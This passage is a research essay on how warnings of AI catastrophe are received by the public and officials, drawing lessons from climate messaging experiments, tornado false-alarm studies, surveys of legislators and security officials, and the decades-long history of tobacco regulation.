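Catastrophic risk may also have become easier to talk about. By September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups and "dial tests", in which people record their reactions while they listen. It had expected audiences to accept talk of catastrophe once a speaker had acknowledged their current worries about AI. Engagious' *AI message testing August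 2026* (2026) reports that speakers also needed to give a real example of harm, and that doing so made a real difference. However, the focus groups were not a randomised trial, and people also responded to the example by bringing up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Longer contact with the argument may change minds more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their views most, as in the Michigan experiment. But the attendees had chosen to come, the survey had no control group, and an audience that starts at 50% is very different from the general public.

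### What climate research adds on distance and deadlines

Climate researchers have tested psychological distance on far more people. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies that measured how distant climate change felt to people and how much they did, or intended to do, about it. The correlation was moderate, at −0.24, so people who felt climate change was more distant tended to do or intend less. The paper also combined 34 experiments, with 57,855 participants in all, that tried to make climate change feel closer. The effect on climate action was 0.03, which accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation between people.

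Seeing climate change as close may be partly a result of caring about it, in which case making it seem closer will not do much. Many people may also already see it as close. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) describes a review of 27 opinion polls from around the world in which most respondents thought climate change was happening now and nearby. Better-designed messages may still help. Langlais and colleagues found that experiments that reduced several kinds of distance at once worked better than those that reduced one, and under the best conditions the effect on personal intentions rose above 0.10.

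Support for the psychological theory behind the idea has also weakened. Construal-level theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time, space, likelihood or social relation. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, repeated a well-known experiment on distance in time as part of a study of 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They found an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment.

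The best evidence for reducing distance comes from Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, who compared eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance raised belief in climate change the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. None of the eleven made people do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less, apparently because the longer exercises had used up their patience. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites these results to defend distance-reducing messages, and notes that the letter also reduces distance between generations. This defence is fair, but the gains are small and came from exercises that take much more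 effort than reading a warning.

Experiments on dates and deadlines have found similar results. *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception* is a meta-analysis of messages that stress either the near or the distant consequences of a behaviour, including campaigns against smoking and drinking. Stressing the near consequences raised people's sense of risk (a correlation of 0.10) and their intention to act (0.07), but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or behaviour.

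In 2018 many news outlets reported that the world had 12 years left to avoid catastrophic climate change. The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment with more than 1,000 people. Those who read an article with the deadline saw climate change as a greater threat and were more likely to want the government to make it a priority. Critics, including some scientists behind the underlying report, had expected the opposite, that such a deadline would make people despair.

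This seems to conflict with *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (2021), which surveyed 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States. Changing how soon the danger seemed did not increase support for policy. People who felt that climate change was urgent were more likely to support low-cost measures, but no more likely to support costly ones that would visibly change how they lived. The two results are compatible because the questions were different. People can tell a researcher that climate should be a priority without giving anything up, while supporting a particular tax or ban means accepting its burdens.

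The wording of a date may matter as well. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports research by Ozlem Tetik and David Faro, who found that phrases like "within 20 years" made environmental threats feel closer and more urgent than phrases like "by 2046", and increased engagement and support for action. *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025) reports that news articles on climate use calendar dates much more often than the "within" wording. Menon and Zhang's forecasts also named calendar years, so their results may slightly understate the effect of a near date. Christiano's "within the next three years" already uses the "within" wording. That wording becomes inaccurate as a document ages, so a memo should probably give the year as well.

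### Why worry rises and policy support does not

People can become more worried just by believing a message. To support a measure, they must also think that the government can reduce the danger, that this measure would do it, and that it is worth its drawbacks. Suppose a warning makes 10 people in 100 newly worried. If half of them think the government can help, and half of those like the measure, support rises by 2.5 points. On a yes-or-no question, a survey the size of Menon and Zhang's would usually detect the 10-point rise in worry, but it would probably miss a rise much smaller than 6.5 points, such as the one in support.

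A message can supply some of those missing steps. In the German and American experiment, changing the dates had no effect, but explaining how changes in consumption could cut emissions raised support even for costly policies. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic politician named a remedy along with the threat, and demand for intervention rose. A forecast that only names a year offers no remedy, so Menon and Zhang's null result may apply more to bare forecasts than to warnings.

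Support for AI policy is also already so high that there is little room to raise it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies, and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. These polls don't measure how much people care about AI compared with other issues. In a June 2025 survey of five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A message that moved AI up that list might influence a politician more than one that raised support from 86% to 90%. The deadline experiment raised the priority people gave to climate change, but few of the experiments on AI have measured priority.

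### What survey experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments read or wrote a single text once, whereas people outside a survey hear about AI for years from company chiefs, neighbours and films. Repetition might preserve an effect like the one Battiston and colleagues found, which faded within two months, or it might bore people, especially if some of the predicted dates pass without incident.

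Real warnings also meet opposition. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement, which set the benefits of AI beside the harms, comes closest to reproducing this. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, about three-fifths as much as the pessimistic statement. But a mild paragraph about benefits reproduces very little of the opposition a warning meets in politics. Opponents there have their own money and speakers, and they can attack the person giving the warning. Party leaders can also tell their supporters what to think of the warning.

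Votes are even further away. In the Michigan experiment, co-writing made people more likely to say they would oppose a politician who cut satellite security, but they said so straight after writing about a disaster. Given that 43% said they would sign a petition and only 3% did, such answers should probably be heavily discounted. Even determined voters may not know whom to choose, since Americans have little confidence in either party to manage the technology, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which reports on the same poll as Labow's.

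Officials learn about public opinion from polls, letters, donors and the people who come to public meetings, not from the average answer to a survey experiment. A message that moves a few people to write every month may therefore affect a legislator more than one that makes everybody slightly more anxious, much as single-issue voters influenced governors in List and Sturm's study. To learn how officials respond to a warning, researchers have to run experiments on officials. A few researchers have persuaded legislators to take part.

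## How officials receive warnings, and what false alarms cost

In late 2021 a non-partisan think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the emails as an experiment with six randomly assigned versions. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral facts with a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar, and the researchers recorded which offices clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

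The journal article on the experiment, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with either of the others. Legislators in both parties engaged as much with emails about ethics as with emails about economic competition. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, and so did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

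A click shows attention, which comes well before support for a policy or a vote, and it may be an aide's click rather than the legislator's. None of the stories warned of a catastrophe predicted for a particular date, so the experiment did not test how legislators would receive such a warning. Stories may even do harm, since *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that they can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Evidence seems safer. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021), state and local policymakers who were shown established expert findings moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

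AI was also a less partisan subject in 2021. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) followed the experiment with a survey of legislative offices, which 129 answered (about 2% of those invited), and studied how three states passed AI laws. They found that early agreement between the parties narrowed as AI became tied to issues on which they already had fixed positions. An email about a wrongful arrest might now divide legislators by their views on policing.

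### Officials who already agree

Surveys show that many officials are concerned about AI. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The researchers cannot rule out causes other than ChatGPT's release, but support for a policy rarely rises 25 points within one party in a year.

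Yet 57% of these officials thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% did not feel well enough informed to make them. Most therefore did not expect to be in a position to act on a warning. Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar views about what AI would do but differed more about how government should respond, so a warning could convince both parties of the danger and still leave them divided over what to do about it.

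National security officials are closer to the decisions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between April and July 2026, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Of those who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they would accept, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

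The 61% includes people whose estimate exactly matched their limit, so it overstates how many think the risk is too high. More than 93% of the sample had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so it also leans towards people who follow the subject. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones but have less power to act on their views.

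Even so, disbelief does not seem to be holding these people back. A 33% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 4% a year. In the worked example, an official who believed this and looked four years ahead would avert an expected loss of 14.8 for a cost of 10, a net gain of 4.8. But the respondents said no institution has a mechanism for acting on a sign that people are losing control of an AI system. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what was missing from defences against AI threats, 59% named speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks.

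National legislators are harder to survey, and the best evidence on their views of AI risk comes from their public statements. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post, used an AI system to search for statements by every member of Congress. About 20 members appeared to take artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) seriously. The search found nothing substantial from 151 others, more than a quarter of Congress. Another AI system scored the statements, and the post describes its scores as noisy. Public silence is also a poor guide to private belief. By September, dozens of members were calling for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

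The other national-level surveys asked about regulation or knowledge rather than danger. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which predates most of what has since alarmed people about AI, found that only 23% of British members of parliament felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society.

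### A warning as an attempt to persuade

*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) proposed treating a warning as an attempt at persuasion, which can fail because of the message, the messenger or the listener. This differs from the common description of a failed warning as a signal that a leader received and ignored. The book *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examined how the American, British and German governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

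Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) concluded that earlier researchers had counted too many warnings. In the closing chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, they write that most reports on the countries concerned were not clearly presented as warnings, or hedged the warning heavily or hid it in routine reporting. An official who read one of these reports in 1994 might honestly not remember having been warned.

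The chapter names six main influences on whether a warning persuades officials. Two concern the people giving it: the credibility and abilities of insiders such as diplomats and analysts, and how hard a small group of respected outsiders presses the case. Three concern the government receiving it: how much it has at stake politically, what else is competing for its attention, and which policies it already prefers. The last is how difficult the danger is to diagnose.

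Meyer (2020) writes in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that experts rarely come across warnings in their own work, but senior officials hear them constantly, usually with a request for money. Officials learn to ask what the speaker wants. They are more likely to believe someone they have met before, whose earlier judgements proved sound and who shares their general outlook. Even with excellent evidence, an AI researcher who has had no previous contact with an official lacks the first two advantages.

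The official's existing agenda matters as much as the speaker. One of the most successful warnings the team found described the human suffering a conflict would cause, but also how it would anger evangelical Christians at home and damage the leader's electoral chances. This brought a distant war within the leader's decision horizon. Recent experience can do the same, as when fresh memories of Kosovo helped efforts to prevent ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001.

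A warning that is vague about the consequences is easy to dismiss, so Meyer wants warners to state the likelihood, timing and scale of the harm. Officials are also more receptive when they can act on a warning today. But proposing a step that officials consider politically impossible damages the speaker's credibility, so someone who believes that only a halt to AI development would be enough may have to choose between an honest recommendation and one that officials will take seriously.

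All four conflicts in the book broke out. Researchers who start from wars miss equally credible, well-argued warnings about wars that never happened, so they cannot say how often an official who heeded such warnings would have been wrong. The theory is also flexible enough to explain almost any failure, since some influence will always have been unfavourable. It would count against the theory if trusted insiders with a clear forecast and a practical plan failed as often as everyone else. Meyer still recommends scepticism when leaders explain why they did not notice a warning.

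Jacob Coxon's warning of September 2026 shows how these influences can work against each other. Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had given up shares in the company, which made self-interest a poor explanation, but had worked there for only four months. The consequence and its date were clear. The agenda was unfavourable because the House had four working days left before the election and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. Solender found members proposing a compulsory off switch, a pause in advanced AI and a new committee, so even members moved by the warning had no single measure to support.

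### The official one rung below

A warning rarely goes straight to the person who can act on it. An aide or civil servant reads it first and decides whether to pass it on, and they may have career reasons for passing it on or holding it back.

Suppose an official hears of a danger that has a 5% chance of occurring each year, and expects to change posts in three years. The chance that the harm arrives before then is 14%. Colleagues will think a little less of the official's judgement after a false alarm, but the official will be blamed for staying silent if the harm arrives. If there is no reward for being right, raising the alarm is in the official's interest only if the blame for silence would be at least six times as bad as the embarrassment of a false alarm. With the same belief about the danger but only 18 months left in the post, the blame would have to be more than twelve times as bad.

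This assumes that officials escape blame once they change posts. If blame would follow them for ten years, the blame for silence would only need to be one and a half times as bad as the embarrassment. A signed and dated record of who received a warning can therefore help counteract the effect of rotation, if somebody checks it later.

The official can also mention the danger deep in a routine report, with qualifications, which is safer than either speaking up or staying silent. If the harm arrives, the official can point to the passage, and if it doesn't, nobody will remember it. This is Weaver's blame avoidance, though the official doesn't face voters, and it would produce the kind of hidden, hedged warnings that Meyer, De Franco and Otto found in the files.

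Speaking plainly can harm an official's career. Mukesh Kapila, a senior official, risked his career by warning about Darfur on BBC radio in 2004. The US Navy removed Captain Brett Crozier from command of an aircraft carrier after his outspoken warning about the coronavirus on board reached too many people. Meyer cites both as examples of the risks that warning sometimes requires. Junior officials will have noticed how such cases end, and their promotion depends on seniors whom a warning may embarrass.

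Rotation also makes trust harder to maintain. If personal contact makes a warning credible, and officials change posts every two or three years, someone warning a department of a harm ten years away must win over four or five officials in turn. Each new official will want to know why the last one did nothing. The briefing papers may be passed on, but the new official has no particular reason to trust their author.

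In Congress, the obstacle may be how offices use staff time. Aides are 27 on average, according to the Institute for Family Studies, and few offices can keep a specialist on every subject. The top Democrat on one House committee told Solender that it "would be a waste" to have staff learn AI in depth when a new select committee could do that work. That is sensible for one office, but if many offices reason the same way, few people in Congress will be able to judge a warning until the committee exists.

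### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The same lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong, and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Many people who issue warnings fear a longer-term version of this, the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make listeners disbelieve later warnings. The best data on it come from American tornado warnings, because the National Weather Service issues thousands of them and anyone can check within the hour whether a tornado came. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms.

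Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm rates, adjusting for other influences on casualties. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more.

This effect is large, but the researchers counted casualties and did not observe anyone ignoring a warning. A region with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast, and those storms could be deadlier for other reasons.

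Surveys of people who receive tornado warnings have produced mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but that residents' impressions of how often warnings were false did not match their county's record. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) found that people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter.

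*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such harm in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take it. Most of this evidence is self-reported, and people may overstate how sensibly they behave, so the surveys do not refute the casualty figures. But they do make it unlikely that each false alarm reduces people's belief in the forecaster by a fixed amount.

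*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports experiments in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and a computer's recommendation. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. The researchers varied how often the computer recommended salt on nights that did not freeze. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, while slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance with the advice and the quality of decisions.

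A simple example shows why giving a probability might help. If salt costs 1 and an untreated freeze costs 6, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above 17%. On 100 nights with a 25% chance, salting every time costs 100 and never salting costs 150, so the right policy is to salt every night even though 75 of the alarms will be false. Officials who hear only "salt tonight" will see a system that is usually wrong, but if they are told the chance is 25%, they can see that it is working as it should.

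### When nothing happens

A quiet year after a warning can mean different things. If someone predicted a harm by a certain date and it did not happen, the prediction was wrong, and listeners should trust its author less. The usual example of officials acting on a false alarm is the 1976 American programme to vaccinate people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

One quiet year, however, is only weak evidence against a warning that gives a low probability. Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the coming year closer to 10% than to 1%, so on his forecast the year will probably pass without one. If it does, an official who had thought 10% and 1% equally likely to be the right figure should lower their credence in 10% only from 50% to just under 48%. Dropping Christiano's view altogether would be as much of a mistake as dropping the salt forecast after one mild night.

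But a long enough record can discredit a forecaster who gives only probabilities. If a forecaster gave each of 29 unrelated disasters a 10% chance, and those forecasts were sound, there would be less than a 5% chance that none of the disasters occurred. A tornado forecaster can make that many forecasts in a season. The gravest AI warnings concern an event that would happen once, so listeners can only check the forecaster on smaller predictions, such as when models will pass a certain test.

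People may also have prevented the harm by heeding the warning. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on correcting computers that stored years as two digits. Very little failed on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. Engineers pointed to the faults they had fixed, while sceptics pointed to countries that had prepared much less and also had few failures. Both kinds of evidence are relevant, because telling a false alarm from an averted harm requires knowing what happened to people who did not act, or what those who acted found and repaired.

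The tornado findings only partly apply to AI. Taking shelter takes a few minutes, while delaying an AI model can cost a company billions, so an official has more reason to act on a doubtful tornado warning than on a doubtful AI one. Tornado warnings also come from a single agency with a record, while AI warnings come from academics, campaigners, company chiefs and former employees. A lawmaker who remembers that "they" predicted a disaster by 2025 may hold it against people who never predicted one. The tornado surveys suggest that such impressions can have little to do with anyone's actual record.

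Warnings about trivial risks can do harm, as false alarms can. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings*, argue that product labels fail because they do not distinguish serious hazards from trivial ones, so people who encounter mostly trivial hazards learn to ignore the labels. AI warnings have a similar problem if the same office receives equally urgent letters about homework, copyright and human extinction.

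The senior Democrat's complaint about Coxon is different because the lawmaker found the claim too extreme to believe when it was made, before any date had passed or any prediction had failed. A more accurate forecasting record would not necessarily make such a claim more believable, though hearing it from a trusted colleague might. The complaint is also one anonymous opinion, and dozens of other members responded to the same warning that week by calling for action.

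AI companies will soon face the practical problem that averted harms are hard to recognise. If Anthropic's next model causes no serious trouble, critics can say the company delayed training for nothing, while the company can say the delay made the model safe. Outsiders will be able to judge between them only if Anthropic publishes which faults it found and fixed during the weeks of delay.

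## Tobacco: a slow harm made present

Tobacco posed the opposite problem to a false alarm. The warning was right and doctors were already counting the deaths, yet governments took 15 years or more to require even a label on the packet. Courts and archives have since opened company and cabinet papers, so historians can see what the people who delayed were thinking.

### From the first studies to the first label

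In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in London, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Doll and Hill compared hospital patients who had lung cancer with similar patients who did not. Of the 649 men with the disease, 2 had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Two German studies had also linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939 and 1943, but according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, few English-language researchers cited them until much later.

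The American companies responded in January 1954 by promising in newspaper advertisements to fund research and by setting up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John Hill, a public relations adviser, persuaded their chief executives to pay for science that would create doubt, which he thought wiser than avoiding science. A month later the British health minister, Iain Macleod, told parliament that there was a link between smoking and lung cancer, but not a simple one. *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection* (Berridge, 2006) reports that he chain-smoked through the press conference that followed.

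| Year | What happened | Years after the 1950 studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | US companies set up their research committee; Britain's health minister accepts a link but promises no action | 4 |
| 1957 | The British government accepts Doll and Hill's conclusions | 7 |
| 1962 | The Royal College of Physicians, a British doctors' body, calls for higher taxes and limits on advertising | 12 |
| 1964 | The US Surgeon General, the government's leading voice on public health, reports that smoking causes lung cancer in men | 14 |
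| 1965 | Congress requires a mild warning on packets; Britain ends cigarette advertising on television | 15 |
| 1971 | Warnings appear on British packets | 21 |
| 1987 | Congress bans smoking on short domestic flights | 37 |
| 2009 | Congress gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco | 59 |

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, moved much faster than Congress, proposing strict rules in the same month as the Surgeon General's report. Its commissioners serve seven-year terms and face no voters. According to Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*, the FTC first wanted a warning that smoking was dangerous and "may cause death from cancer". Congress stepped in and settled on "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health".

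The 1965 Act, the first federal law on smoking and health, required no warning in advertisements. It also stopped the FTC from requiring one until mid-1969, which blocked a stronger rule that was nearly ready. The Act's stated aims, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, included protecting commerce and the national economy.

### Why ministers had little reason to act

A British 15-year-old who started smoking in 1956 would turn 60 in 2001, the year of the twelfth general election since then. Most of the harm therefore lay far beyond any minister's decision horizon. Persuading adults to quit would have saved lives sooner, but nobody could have identified the people saved, and the Treasury would have noticed the lost tax revenue within months.

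Tobacco supplied 16% of British central government revenue in 1950. In the spring of 1956 the cabinet discussed whether to warn the public about smoking. According to the cabinet secretary's notes, reported in *Smoking?* (Brown, 2008), the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, put life expectancy at 73 for smokers and 74 for non-smokers, and said the Treasury thought its revenue outweighed the difference. Macmillan wanted to delay the health minister's statement until after the budget, so the most important decision horizon that spring was a few weeks.

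In 1955 Macleod told the Commons that one advisory committee had recommended constantly informing the public of the risk, and that he was waiting to hear from another (Hansard, 1955). The following March the health ministry's top civil servant told the Treasury that it was best "to keep the subject as quiet as we are allowed to". Between 1956 and 1960, according to The Atlantic's *Smoking and Health*, local authorities spent £3,624 on teaching people about smoking, while the industry spent £38 million on advertising, more than 10,000 times as much.

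Revenue alone cannot explain the delay, because a higher tax could have both cut smoking and raised money. Enoch Powell, then health minister, pointed this out in November 1961. If a packet costs 10, of which 7 is tax, and a 10% price rise cuts sales by 4%, then adding 2 to the tax raises the price by 20% and cuts sales by 8%. For every 100 packets sold before, 92 are sold after, but the tax collected rises from 700 to 828. Powell called health education without a tax rise "merely humbug".

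Officials replied that a tax would penalise the poor, raise the cost of living and damage tobacco-growing Rhodesia, and the Treasury opposed taxing cigarettes more heavily than pipes and cigars. Most of these objections concerned people who would feel the loss immediately. Kinlen (*Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, 2005) recalls that 80% of British men smoked in 1950, so smokers were the majority of male voters.

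Ministers still worried about voters in 1968, when the Labour health minister proposed banning the gift coupons in cigarette packets. Richard Crossman, a senior colleague, wrote in his diary that such bans "made us intensely unpopular". He held the bill up because an election was approaching, although it was almost two years away.

### How much of the delay did the industry cause?

The best-known explanation for the delay is that tobacco companies organised a campaign of doubt. The companies' own papers strongly support this explanation, and *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes a strategy that began almost immediately after the 1950 studies and included hiring renowned scientists. The doubt was also useful to politicians. When an MP mentioned the "known connection" between smoking and lung cancer in February 1957, others shouted "Not known" (Hansard, 1957).

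Some doubt was sincere, however. Doctors were used to proving causes in the laboratory, and few had seen statistics used this way. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that correlation does not prove causation, and early data seemed to show that smokers who inhaled were less likely to have lung cancer than those who did not. Fisher advised British tobacco manufacturers, but he also believed the state should give people data and let them decide.

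In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and other American researchers answered those who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, in a passage that *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes. They argued that if smoking were harmless, and smokers still got lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, some hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found or even suggested such a cause.

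Berridge argues that "denial and delay" does not adequately describe what happened in Britain. The British industry worked closely with government and relied much less on public relations than the American one. It gave £250,000 for medical research, and a visiting American was surprised that it did not know how the money had been spent. Yet Britain took six years longer than the United States to put warnings on packets, though it ended television advertising sooner. Imperial Tobacco's statistician did send the government a competing analysis, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a country can delay for a long time without a large campaign to spread doubt.

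Doubt about the science also explains government policy in the 1950s better than in the 1960s. By 1962 ministers accepted the Royal College's evidence, and surveys showed that most people had heard of the link. Lord Hailsham, who led the cabinet committee on smoking, still told manufacturers that the government did not intend "any catastrophic change in smoking habits". The committee's officials thought strong measures could not last unless public attitudes changed first.

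At its press conference, the Royal College tried to make the danger feel immediate. When a reporter remarked that a heavy smoker's risk was only one in 23, the College's president asked whether he would fly with an airline that crashed one plane in 23. *Medicine and the Public* (Berridge, 2007) takes this exchange from a colleague's memories. The comparison presented a risk built up over thousands of cigarettes as the risk of a single flight. It made headlines and the report sold out within days, but Hailsham soon judged that public interest had faded enough for the government to say nothing.

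### Harm to people who do not smoke

As long as smokers seemed to harm only themselves, ministers could call smoking a personal choice. In 1962, Enid Russell Smith, a British health official, saw the weakness of this position, noting that the state already restricted alcohol and drugs because of their effects on others.

In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported on 91,540 non-smoking wives whom researchers had followed for 14 years. Women whose husbands smoked 20 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about twice as often as women whose husbands did not smoke. In 1986 the Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, concluded that other people's smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1987 and extended the ban to flights of up to six hours in 1989, according to CDC's *Legislation*.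 California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces in 1995, as did Ireland in 2004 and England in 2007.

Later reviews estimated that living with a smoker raises the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30%, far less than smoking does. The smaller harm still led to stricter laws. Airline passengers breathing other people's smoke had not chosen the risk, and they felt the discomfort during the flight, whatever happened 30 years later. A ban therefore gave voters a benefit they could notice before the next election.

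The new evidence was only one of the causes. Minnesota had restricted smoking in public places in 1975, six years before Hirayama's paper, and British surveys in the early 1960s had found that people objected to smoke mainly as a nuisance. Smoking among American adults had also fallen from about 42% in 1965 to 27% in 1986, so the politicians who voted for the flight ban risked offending a much smaller share of adults.

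The bans also changed smokers' behaviour. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies in 2002 and found that smoke-free workplaces reduced the share of employees who smoked by 3.8 percentage points, and that continuing smokers smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. Larger studies found smaller effects on heart attacks. Heart attack admissions fell by 40% in the small city of Helena, Montana, during a six-month ban, while a study of all England found that they fell by 2.4% after the 2007 law, or about 1,200 fewer emergency admissions in the first year.

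### Harm to children

Even people who think adults should be free to harm themselves rarely say the same of children. In 1995 the head of the FDA, David Kessler, began calling smoking a paediatric disease, because most adult smokers had started as teenagers. This shifted the focus from cancer decades later to the cigarettes a 14-year-old might buy that day.

The FDA's 1996 rule banned sales to under-18s, required shops to check the age of anyone who looked under 27, and restricted advertising near schools. President Clinton announced it a little over ten weeks before standing for re-election, evidently expecting a rule about children to win votes. Crossman, by contrast, had thought a ban on coupons too dangerous two years before a vote, partly because it would annoy children and families.

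In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rule, deciding that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) describes how the bill that finally gave the FDA that authority in 2009 also required it to reissue the 1996 rule. The FDA could now regulate the ingredients of cigarettes that adults smoke, though it may not ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. Concern for children had helped to produce a general power over tobacco 13 years after the first rule.

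The share of American high-school students who had smoked in the past month rose from 27.5% in 1991 to 36.4% in 1997, then fell to 21.9% by 2003. Cigarette prices also rose sharply in those years, so we cannot attribute the fall to the change in framing alone.

Tobacco companies also presented smoking as a children's issue and ran their own programmes against youth smoking. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that internal documents show the programmes' real purpose was to fight regulation. The programmes either had no effect or increased smoking among young people. *Harmful Marketing* describes a campaign supposedly aimed at parents in states that were considering limits on marketing, which the industry used to reassure politicians that they did not need to act.

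### Lawsuits

For four decades, smokers who sued the tobacco companies almost always lost, largely because juries thought they had chosen the risk. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued on behalf of the state, which unlike the smokers had not chosen the risk, to recover what it had spent on treating them. Counting the harm as medical bills also removed the problem of delay, because although the cancers had taken decades to appear, the state had already paid to treat them.

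Moore didn't need a vote in the legislature, and he went ahead even though Mississippi's governor sued to stop him. Other states followed. In November 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four had settled separately. The agreement included several restrictions from the FDA's 1996 rule, which the Supreme Court struck down 16 months after the agreement. A broader national settlement had failed in Congress.

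A lawsuit can continue past an election, and it forces companies to hand over documents, though politics still has some influence because most states elect their attorneys general. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* credits the American cases with exposing how companies had recruited scientists to play down the effects of smoking, including on non-smokers. But the settlement payments shrink when cigarette sales fall, so the states acquired some of the financial interest in smoking that Macmillan's Treasury had.

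### Banning sales by date of birth

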